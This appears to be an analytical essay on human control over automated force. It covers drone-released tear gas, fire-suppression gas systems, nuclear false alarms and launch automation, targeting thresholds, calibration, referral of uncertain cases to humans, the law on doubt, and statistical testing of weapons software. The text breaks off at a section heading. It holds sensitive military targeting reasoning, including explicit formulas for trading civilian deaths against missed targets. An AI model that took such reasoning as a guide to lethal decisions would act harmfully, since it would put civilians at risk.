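Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to protesting farmers in February 2024. In such operations, a commander typically authorises the gas and a remote operator releases it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require this arrangement, because it regulates the purpose of a release and does not mention who or what must trigger it. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* recommends that the treaty's members settle which means of delivering riot-control agents are illegal and issue guidance on the others. That guidance would be a good place for a rule on automatic release.

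Police could in principle connect a drone of this kind to software that gives people threat scores. Suppose the software scores everyone in a square from camera footage, one man gets 95%, and a drone drops a canister beside him. If 40 people are standing in the cloud, 39 of them suffer because of where they stood, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

A threat score is therefore the wrong kind of evidence for releasing gas. Whoever decides has to judge whether it is acceptable to expose everyone in the area, whether they have a way out, and whether any of them are small children or people with asthma. Knowing how dangerous one man is doesn't answer any of these questions. Software might help by counting people or spotting a locked gate, but it would have to be built and tested for that task.

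Pepper rounds burst when they hit someone, which makes them closer to an aimed weapon, so a threat score could at least help determine who gets hit. The irritant still spreads to people nearby, especially indoors, and a round that strikes an eye can do permanent damage.

The argument about delay is strongest in schools, where a gunman may kill someone every few seconds. In 2022 the American company Axon proposed putting drones with Tasers in schools. Most of its ethics board resigned and the company paused the project. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has since offered schools drones that carry a pepper irritant. Its own pilots fly them from Texas. Florida put public money into a trial in 2025.

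With these drones, a person is already watching the video and steering through the corridors, so requiring that person to decide whether to fire adds perhaps a second. Identifying the gunman takes longer, because the person holding the gun may be a plain-clothes officer or a pupil who has just wrestled it away, and software would face the same difficulty. Pupils sheltering in a locked classroom also cannot leave if the irritant drifts in. The need for speed is a good reason to station the drone in the building beforehand, but not to let it fire by itself.

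### Automatic gas in a burning room

Engineers have decades of experience with machines that release a dangerous gas automatically. Fixed carbon dioxide systems protect ships' engine rooms and rooms full of electrical equipment. When detectors sense a fire, the system floods the room with gas to cut off the fire's oxygen, which can also suffocate anyone inside. In a 2000 report, the US Environmental Protection Agency counted 72 deaths and 145 injuries from accidents with these systems since 1975. Many of the accidents happened during maintenance. In July 1998, a system at a government laboratory in Idaho went off without warning when there was no fire, killing one member of a crew working on the electrical supply.

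Engineers and regulators responded with several safeguards:

- An alarm sounds before the gas flows, and a delay gives people time to get out.
- Some gas systems have an abort switch, which holds back the release while someone presses it.
- A lockout valve lets workers block the pipe by hand before they go in.

The abort switch lets someone veto a release, while the closed valve requires someone's permission, since no gas can flow until a person reopens it. The fire grows during the delay, but designers accept some damage to equipment so that people can leave the room before the gas is released.

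Nobody concluded that a person must approve every release, and human approval would not have been enough. In May 2019, ten people died on a cargo ship under repair in Shandong, China, reportedly after a crew member set off the system by mistake. Making sure that no one was in the room was a better safeguard, and it is hard to object to automatic release in a room that is reliably empty.

That solution only partly carries over to weapons. Engineers know the room, its doors and who works there, and everyone inside wants to obey the alarm. Police using tear gas can copy some of this by giving a warning, waiting and keeping an exit open, but people in a city under missile attack have no exit.

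### Petrov, the Moon and the missing data

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the usual example of a person who kept a machine's error from starting a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983 the early-warning system he was monitoring reported five American missiles about 20 minutes from Soviet territory. Procedure required him to pass the warning on, but he treated it as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

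The political scientist Nathan Orlando retells the episode in the journal *Survival*. He thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, according to a Russian summary in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*. That is hard to know, because they could have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack.

Petrov relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the satellites did not measure. His case supports having a check that uses separate evidence and is allowed to contradict the warning. It does not prove that only a person can do the checking, because a present-day language model could make the same inference in seconds.

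Orlando also describes an American false alarm. On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned of a Soviet missile attack with a stated certainty of 99.9%. Its signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. The station corrected the mistake before anyone informed the president.

Nobody could have known whether "99.9%" was well calibrated, because there had been no real attacks to compare it with, and there still have been none. A system that correctly reports no attack on 99.9% of quiet days would still raise a false alarm about every three years, and so far all of its alarms would have been false. Developers can test whether software recognises a missile, since countries regularly conduct test launches, but they cannot test whether it recognises the start of a nuclear war. This gives the irreversibility argument a firmer basis than the size of the harm alone, because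 any rule for trusting a sufficiently reliable machine would need a reliability figure that nobody can obtain.

### Does delay kill in a nuclear crisis?

An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have less time, and Orlando thinks newer delivery systems could leave as little as three minutes. A leader who waits for confirmation may lose his missiles, his communications or his life.

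Firing back does not stop the missiles already on their way. The strongest argument for firing quickly is that it might destroy some missiles the enemy has not yet launched. Otherwise, retaliation is useful only as a threat that deters the attack, and for that the enemy only has to believe that retaliation will come, even hours later. A country with submarines hidden at sea can wait. A country whose whole arsenal sits in known places could lose its ability to retaliate if it waits, but moving or hiding the weapons would solve that problem with less risk than preparing to launch faster.

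The Soviet Union tried another solution with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a system that monitored for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. Perimeter automated the delegation but left the final decision to a person. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want a similar system for the United States.

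Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a government that automates its weapons in order to threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and the leader could always back down. If a computer will carry it out, the leader can't back down, and the threat becomes more believable.

Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes an experiment with more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they intervene. Some participants read that people would decide on the attack, others that an automated system would. With automation, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to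 support backing down. Most participants did not change their position, and answering a survey is very different from facing a real ultimatum. Still, the experiment identifies an advantage of automation besides speed and accuracy, which is that a threat is more convincing when no one can call off the attack. That is also why a false alarm would be so dangerous.

A government could gain some of this advantage by bluffing, since outsiders cannot easily check whether such a system exists. The same difficulty would make a ban on automated launch hard to verify.

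### What the nuclear rules leave open

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The one-sentence statement doesn't define control or provide for inspections, and Russia is not part of it. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, treats it as only a starting point. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

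Software can shape a nuclear decision without making it, which is the harder problem. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission, where it analyses large streams of data. In a speech that July, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quoted him and warned that the speed AI adds may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

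Some of this software could make war less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could detect a failing sensor. A good filter might have recognised the Moon's radar echo in 1960 as a false alarm. But Agahi cautions that judging whether a launch is a threat is harder than detecting it, because that judgement depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

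The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the American military is also building AI into systems that predict an enemy's nuclear launch, so that forces can disable the missiles on the ground. If such a system wrongly predicts a launch and a president orders conventional bombing of the launchers, the other government may fire its remaining missiles before it loses them too. A machine's false positive would then have started the war, even though people had made every decision to launch, in keeping with the US-Chinese statement.

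The nuclear clause in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill is just as narrow. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) forbids the defence secretary to use AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang points out that the committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on 2 June. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would bar AI from selecting nuclear targets or executing a launch. The Biden administration's 2022 policy was broader in another way, because it kept a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

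| Rule | Warning of an attack | Choice of targets | Decision to launch | Carrying out the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration's policy, 2022 | Human in the loop where critical | Human in the loop where critical | Made by the president | Human in the loop where critical |
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Senate committee's bill, 2026 | Not covered | AI allowed | AI banned | Not covered |
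| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | May need senior approval | AI banned | Human judgement required | AI banned |

Targeting matters because a president in a crisis would have only minutes to choose among options that others had prepared. If software chose the targets in each option, the president would still decide whether to launch but would have little chance to question those targets.

The committee's ban is stalled along with the rest of the defence bill. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

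Even if the ban passes, it may not last, because it belongs to a section described in its own text as "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature" enough to need less direct oversight. A temporary rule suits drones, because an army can measure and reduce their error rates. For nuclear launch, it implies that a human needs to decide only until the software is good enough. The irreversibility argument supports a permanent rule, at least while nobody can test a machine on the event it is meant to recognise.

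## Setting the level of certainty required before force

An army can measure how often its software mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher, but it still has to decide how many such mistakes to accept. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability at or above which an attack may go ahead. A commander can report that he was "reasonably certain" without giving a figure, but an engineer has to enter one before the software can flag anything.

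### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an officer gives a vehicle a probability p of being a launcher and 1 − p of being a civilian lorry. The threshold follows in four steps:

1. If he holds fire and the vehicle is a launcher, he has spared a real target, which may fire again. Count that harm as 1.
2. If he attacks and the vehicle is a lorry, he has killed civilians. Count that harm as k, the number of times worse it is to attack a civilian wrongly than to spare a real target.
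3. Holding fire then has an expected harm of p, and attacking has an expected harm of (1 − p) × k.
4. Attacking does less expected harm when (1 − p) × k is smaller than p, which happens when p is greater than k/(k + 1).

Let k be how many times worse it is to hit a lorry by mistake than to leave a launcher unhit. If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises to 90% when k is 9 and to 99% when k is 99. If the army strikes targets that are each 90% likely to be launchers, it expects to hit nine launchers for every lorry. When k is 9, the harm of hitting that lorry equals the benefit of hitting the nine launchers.

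The value of k depends on the situation. If the army has an even chance of finding the launcher again before it fires, the expected harm from holding fire is halved, so k doubles from 9 to 18 and the threshold rises to about 95%. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, the expected harm from holding fire is greater and the threshold falls.

The presence of bystanders raises the threshold again. If the blast will do harm b to people nearby, whatever the vehicle turns out to be, the threshold becomes (k + b)/(k + 1). With k at 9 and b at 0.5, the threshold is 95%, and once b reaches 1, no degree of certainty about the vehicle is enough. IHL is more permissive than this calculation because it forbids harm to bystanders only when that harm is "excessive".

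### Why the score must be calibrated

The formula requires a true probability, but software produces a score. The score can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the vehicles scored at 90% for being launchers are launchers. Suppose an army sets k = 9 and attacks vehicles that score 90%, but only 70% of them are launchers. It hits three lorries for every seven launchers, as if k were about 2.3, and so gives civilians less weight than it chose to.

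Calibration matters most near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% cut-off, where it does not matter whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

The hard part of testing is telling 89% certainty from 91%, or 98% from 99%, and cases that close to the threshold may be rare.

A score can also lose its calibration after testing, for instance when an enemy changes how it hides or the underlying data change. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, ask who is responsible for the accuracy of satellite data that a private company supplies, and how far a commander can be expected to question that data. A score that is accurate on average may still be too high for one group of people.

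Human certainty needs the same check. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal into more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq from 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those civilians were bystanders near a real target, so the figure doesn't measure how often the coalition mistook civilians for fighters. But Khan and Gopal traced many of the deaths to intelligence that had made this mistake, and a force that trusted its own figures would have greatly overestimated its judgement.

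### Screening a million people

Software makes many more mistakes when it searches a whole population, because most of the people it screens are civilians. A city of 1,000,000 people in which 2% are fighters would have 20,000 fighters and 980,000 civilians. The table shows the results when the software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, and when an improved version flags the same share of fighters but only 0.1% of civilians.

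| | 1% of civilians flagged | 0.1% of civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,800 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 65% | about 95% |
| Highest k at which that share would be enough | 1.8 | 18 |

A developer could truthfully advertise the weaker version as 99% accurate on civilians, even though more than a third of its flags are wrong. Even the better version falls short when k is 99, because 99% of its flags would have to be right. To achieve that, it could flag no more than about one civilian in 5,400.

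The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fighters are in the area. If the army moves the weaker version, unchanged and with the same error rates, to a city where only 0.2% of people are fighters, the software flags 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians, so about 15% of its flags are correct.

A list can be accurate on average and still include people who fall below the threshold. Suppose that, of the 18,980 people the better version flags, the 1,000 with the lowest scores are only 50% likely to be fighters. The list as a whole is still 95% right, but at k = 9 the army should drop those 1,000 names, because the threshold applies to each person. The threshold also doesn't limit the total number of civilians attacked. An army that attacked everyone on the 95% list would attack 980 civilians.

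More evidence can make up for a weak flag if it is independent of the flag. In the weaker version's list, the odds that a flagged person is a fighter are about 1.8 to 1. If analysts then find a separate sign ten times as common among fighters as among civilians, the odds rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A sign equally common in both groups does not change the odds, however suspicious it looks.

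### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Instead of choosing between attacking and holding fire, a system can refer the case to a person. C. K. Chow published the classic rule for this in 1970. If either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of c, the software should decide alone only when its chance of being wrong is below c. With c at 0.2, it classifies a case as a target when the probability that it is one is above 80%, classifies it as not a target when that probability is below 20%, and refers everything in between.

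For lethal force the two mistakes have different costs, so the zones become lopsided. Let r be the cost of asking a person, again counting a spared target as 1. Attacking without asking is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × k is less than r, which means that p must exceed 1 − r/k. Holding fire without asking is worthwhile if p is below r. With k at 99, the zones look like this:

| Situation | Cost of asking (r) | Clear automatically | Ask a person | Attack automatically |
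|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher is parked and being watched | 0.05 | Below 5% | 5% to 99.95% | Above 99.95% |
| The launcher may leave within minutes | 0.5 | Below 50% | 50% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |
| Asking would take so long that the target is as good as lost | 0.99 or more | Below 99% | Never | Above 99% |

If the software's scores can be trusted only up to 99%, no case in the first two rows qualifies for automatic attack. Cases can still qualify for automatic clearance, because wrongly attacking a civilian is weighted 99 times as heavily as wrongly clearing a fighter. An army could therefore let software rule people out as targets by itself, but not approve an attack. A ship's missile defence (last row) is different because there is no time to ask a person, so the choice is again between firing and holding fire.

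Automatic clearance still has drawbacks. In the city of a million, the weaker version clears 972,200 people, including 2,000 fighters, so "cleared" should mean only that nobody attacks the person on present evidence. It also leaves 27,800 people for human review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than 4,600 hours, which gives an overstretched headquarters a strong reason to shorten them.

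Chow's rule in its simple form also assumes that whoever receives the case gets it right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats the rule as a special case of a wider problem called learning to defer, in which the second judge makes mistakes too. For example, if the software has low confidence in its reading of a blurred night image, Chow's rule refers the image to an officer, who may do no better with the same blur. A good deferral rule would refer the cases where the officer has information the software lacks, such as a report from a patrol in the same street.

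An army can add such a rule to a model it has bought without retraining the model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives deferral rules for trained models and proves that one of them is equivalent to Chow's. But all these methods depend on reasonably accurate probability estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far from the true values. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the best rule partly in terms of the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. That gap is hard to estimate in war because an army may never learn whether the person it killed was a fighter.

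### The legal rule on doubt

Additional Protocol I deals with uncertainty in two stages. Under article 57, those who plan an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, under article 50 that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 applies a similar presumption to homes, schools and other objects normally in civilian use.

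The presumption is one-sided, like the unequal zones above, because doubt can stop an attack but can never justify one. The law therefore permits software that only rules people out as targets. The duty to verify also affects when a system should refer a decision to a person. If someone with better information is available and there is time to ask, asking is feasible, and an automatic attack on an uncertain target would be hard to defend.

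The treaty does not say how much doubt is enough, and governments and lawyers have filled the gap differently:

| Reading of "doubt" | Who takes it | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any doubt protects the person | The Netherlands, Spain and the Special Court for Sierra Leone | High, and the same in every case |
| Only substantial doubt does, and it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops | France and the United Kingdom | Lower, especially when troops are in danger |
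| It depends on the stakes | The ICRC | Moves with k |
| Some doubt is acceptable if the commander acts in good faith and takes feasible steps to verify | The United States since 2023 | No level stated |

The United States is not a party to the protocol. Its 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. One reason it gave, quoted in Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts's Articles of War post, was that fighters might exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but added that the law does not stop commanders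 from "acting at the speed of relevance".

Critics point out that the manual doesn't say how much information overturns the presumption of civilian status. In a survey of the debate for Articles of War, Arthur van Coller reports the lawyer Brian Cox's complaint that the instruction isn't useful unless officers are also told what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. Van Coller would drop the word "presume" and have soldiers treat a doubtful target as civilian while they keep checking. That is easier to teach, but it still leaves open when they may stop.

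Michael Schmitt thinks it is a mistake to look for a single level of certainty. In his Articles of War post, he argues that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. The formula already reflects this, since a more valuable target means a smaller k, so his objection applies to a fixed percentage for every attack but not to k/(k + 1). Schmitt and Schauss (2019) wrote the relations as formulae in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, but they warned against turning targeting into a mechanical calculation and declined to name any threshold.

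The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting says that the standard of certainty cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial and must reflect "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) builds on the related principle that the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. Soldiers clearing a trench can see which enemies are too badly wounded to fight. A helicopter crew often can't, so the law requires less of them. The article argues by the same reasoning that an anti-tank weapon that might mistake a construction vehicle for a tank is not unlawful in itself, though using it near a building site may be.

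This is a fair way to judge a person after the event, but a poor way to set a threshold for a machine. The formula does not require less certainty when good evidence is hard to get. If it did, an army could meet a weaker standard by using a weapon that detects less. Article 57 partly prevents this, since it also obliges planners to choose their weapons with a view to sparing civilians.

### The Razzo family's houses

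On 21 September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. In Just Security, the legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque examined the coalition's partly redacted report on the strike. Intelligence had placed the armed group ISIL in a building next to the houses. A drone then filmed the houses for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, but no women or children. The coalition interpreted the gate as "access control" and the absence of weapons as ISIL's usual caution.

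Men open gates at family homes as well as at headquarters. If they do so about equally often at both, the footage did not change the odds that the building was a headquarters, and the only other evidence was a nearby building and a shared road. Haque finds no sign in the report that further surveillance was impossible or that waiting would have done any harm, so requiring more evidence would have had little downside. He concludes that the strike failed every plausible reading of the doubt rule, though he acknowledges that the redacted parts might contain stronger evidence.

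Being near a military site is generally weak evidence that a building is a military target. In 2026, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. Article 52 specifically names schools.

### Haque's minimum

Balancing the two harms can also push the threshold too low. Suppose a soldier sees a man in a market and suspects that he is wearing a bomb. A real bomber would kill 20 people, while shooting an innocent man kills one. If every death counts the same, k is 1/20 and the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. The soldier could then shoot a man who was 95% likely to be innocent.

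In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) considers results like this sufficient reason to reject what he calls the Balancing Approach. He argues that it ignores the moral differences between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. Under his alternative, a soldier may not attack unless he reasonably believes that the person is a combatant, and no military gain can lower this minimum. In the later essay, Haque asks for "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence", which has to mean more than 50%.

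Above that minimum, the required certainty rises with how serious a mistake would be, and killing weighs more than failing to save. Suppose a fighter, if spared, would kill one person on average. Counting lives alone gives k = 1 and a threshold of 50%. If killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to prevent a death, k is 10 and the threshold rises to 10/11, about 91%. For most targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque demands "conclusive reason" to believe that they are combatants. Many people on a list of threat scores would be in that position, at home or on the road, and a list that is 65% right would fall far short of that standard.

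Following Haque's minimum can lead to more innocent deaths than shooting. If the man at the market is 40% likely to be a bomber, holding fire leads to eight expected innocent deaths and shooting him to 0.6. Someone who cares only about the number of innocent deaths will find it perverse to hold fire. Haque's defenders can answer that soldiers may not kill a man they think is probably innocent, even to save others, and that they should first look for another way to stop him. Haque also requires soldiers to accept as much risk to themselves as it takes to reach the necessary certainty, and to hold fire if they can't reach it or won't take the risk.

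*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum level of certainty but sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, partly because it is hard to build a rule on what soldiers believe. It rejects the extra weight Haque gives to killing above that level as double counting. This objection holds if k already allows for the wrong of killing an innocent person, but not if k compares only numbers of deaths.

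A minimum is easy to add to a machine's threshold, which becomes the higher of the minimum and k/(k + 1). The minimum also helps guard against anyone inflating a target's value to get an attack approved.

### Can anyone choose k?

Many people are uneasy about k because it seems to put a price on a life. The ratio compares two harms and involves no money, but a stronger reason for unease is that some wrongs may be unacceptable whatever harm they prevent. Haque's minimum and an outright ban on certain attacks both allow for this view. Within those limits, an army still has to decide when to fire, and any cut-off it uses implies a maximum value for k. Commanders who knowingly attacked people from the 65% list would be treating a civilian's death as less than twice as bad as a fighter's escape. Leaving the ratio unwritten would only make it harder for anyone to challenge.

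A harder problem is that a precise number can hide who chose it and why. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score for human control over software that attacks computer networks and picks its own targets. The score adds up five ratings between 0 and 1:

- how well the state understands the weapon (weight 0.25)
- how well it can predict the weapon's actions (0.25)
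- whether it can override them (0.30)
- how much time it has to intervene (0.10)
- whether it can audit them afterwards (0.10).

A weapon must score at least 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R) to pass, where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15, so the pass mark is 0.875 when π is 85% and 0.98 when the targets are wholly civilian. The term 1 − 1/15 has the same form as the threshold for k = 14, but here it is a minimum rating for the override, not a probability.

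These figures are not based on data. Nayak and colleagues call the weights "illustrative, not fitted" and note that no court has adopted R = 15. They designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set the weights but did not convene it. Their negative result does not depend on the weights, because all eleven real cyber operations they rated, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, fell below the standard on every one of the five ratings.

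The positive result is much weaker. Only a hypothetical defensive system passed, scoring 0.91 against a pass mark of 0.875. The same system failed when three separate runs of a language model rated it, with scores between 0.80 and 0.82. Adding up the ratings can also hide a serious defect. A weapon rated 0.60 for its override and perfect on everything else scores 0.88 and passes, so Nayak and colleagues also require each rating to be checked separately. An official who wanted to approve a borderline weapon would have a lot of discretion to do so.

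*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and similar systems, has 22 adjustable weights and states that they are not empirically calibrated. It recommends showing the separate scores beside the total and reporting how the ranking changes under at least three sets of weights. An army could similarly record whether a proposed attack would pass with k set to 9, 99 and 999. If it passes at all three, the choice of k hardly matters. If it passes only at 9, a named officer, not the company that supplied the software, should have to defend that choice.

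### Loosening the threshold under pressure

Even a well-chosen threshold may not last. Israeli officers reportedly changed the threshold for Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza. An army that runs short of targets can find more by lowering the threshold. The list's overall accuracy will understate the effect of this change because it averages the added, lower-scoring people with those already on the list.

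Suppose a commander lowers the cut-off for the city of a million, so that the better version catches 95% of fighters instead of 90% but flags 1% of civilians instead of 0.1%. This adds 1,000 fighters and 8,820 civilians to the list. About 66% of the people on the whole list are fighters, but only about 10% of those added are. By accepting these additions, the commander treats letting one fighter go as nearly nine times as bad as wrongly targeting one civilian, which is the reverse of k = 9.

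Governments can also remove the people who would object. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm against the advice of senior officers. American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then. The cut did not necessarily cause those deaths, because the United States also fought a large war in the same period. The backlash may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme. The targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026 has new material on reducing civilian harm but also states that AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV.

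A threshold that exists only as a software setting is easy to change without anyone noticing. An army could require a senior officer to sign for every change and for an estimate of how many of the newly added people are civilians. In the example above, that estimate would be 8,820.

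## Testing whether a system is reliable enough

An army that has chosen a decision threshold still needs evidence that its software meets it. If the army treats attacking a civilian as 99 times worse than sparing a real target, it can accept at most one wrongful attack in 100. Twenty successful strikes in a row would not show that the software meets this limit, because a system that fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of the same result.

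### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests in which nothing goes wrong. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule follows in three steps:

1. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n.
2. Find the value of p at which that chance is 5%, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would be even less likely.
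3. Take logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Wrongful attacks in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would result in ten wrongful attacks out of 10,000 in ten days at the pace of American strikes on Iran (up to 1,000 targets a day).

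The 95% describes the test, not the weapon, and means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. A supplier could exploit this by repeating the test and reporting only the best run. Over 14 runs, such a system would have a slightly better than even chance of completing at least one without a failure, so testers have to count every run, including any abandoned partway.

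A good system can also fail the test. To have a 90% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, a system needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. If one failure occurs, testers can still support the same claim, but they need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure.

When software screens a population, each civilian it examines is a trial. In the imagined city of a million people, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 5,400 if its list was to be 99% right. To show that its error rate is below that, testers would have to run about 16,000 civilians through it without a single false flag.

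Live trials on this scale are affordable only for some weapons. At $400 each, 3,000 attack drones cost $1.2 million, but 3,000 missiles at $1 million each cost $3 billion. Developers therefore rely heavily on recorded video and simulation. Simulated trials are cheap, but they include only the situations the programmers thought of, so even a million runs will not include a hay lorry with a long pipe on its roof if no programmer imagined one.

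The trials also have to be independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a developer tests software on 3,000 images from 30 drone flights, 100 from each. The software will tend to get images of the same truck in the same light all right or all wrong. If the correlation within a flight is 0.5, the usual correction for clustered samples makes the 3,000 images equivalent to about 59 independent trials. A test with no errors then shows a failure rate below about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would show.

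### Why the figure may not hold in war

Even a sound test measures the failure rate only for the mix of conditions tested. Suppose software makes a wrongful attack one time in 10,000 over farmland and one time in 50 in towns. If 95% of the trials take place over farmland and the rest in towns, the average is about 1.1 in 1,000. If the fighting then shifts until half the attacks are in towns, the same software's rate rises to about 1 in 100, or about 100 wrongful attacks in every 10,000 instead of 11.

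Testers can avoid this by testing each set of conditions separately. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each would take 3,000 error-free trials per combination, or 72,000 in total. Testing only a few combinations and forbidding the weapon's use in the others would take fewer trials.

An enemy also looks for ways to fool a sensor and repeats the ones that work. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, recounts an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot unseen. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, so its failure rate on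 walking Marines was no guide to how it would perform against people trying to fool it.

Those were false negatives, but an enemy can also cause false positives, for instance by putting a dummy launcher on a civilian lorry. The enemy has a motive to do this if the civilian deaths will embarrass the attacker.

Software failures may also come in batches. Soldiers sometimes all make the same mistake, as when a headquarters gives them bad intelligence, but many of their mistakes are individual ones because they differ in training, eyesight and nerves. Ten thousand drones with the same software share every flaw in it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that early snow will expose a flaw that makes one attack in ten wrongful, and that the software otherwise makes no mistakes. The average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but an army that makes 10,000 attacks has a 99% chance of no wrongful attacks and a 1%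 chance of about 1,000. Even 3,000 trials would not reveal the flaw if none of them took place in snow.

Finally, the software may change after testing. Most military AI learns from a fixed set of data before anyone uses it, but a continual-learning system keeps updating in the field. In a commentary carried by Homeland Security News Wire, Ayeza Areej points out that certification establishes only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one point in time. A continual-learning weapon could pass its tests and later learn from battlefield data to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. The enemy can influence that learning through camouflage and electronic warfare. Areej notes that the reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine did not involve continual-learning systems.

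Freezing the software solves this problem but lets it go out of date as the enemy adapts. An army that updates its drones every two weeks would in principle need 3,000 new clean trials each time, unless it could show that the update had left the drones' earlier behaviour unchanged.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

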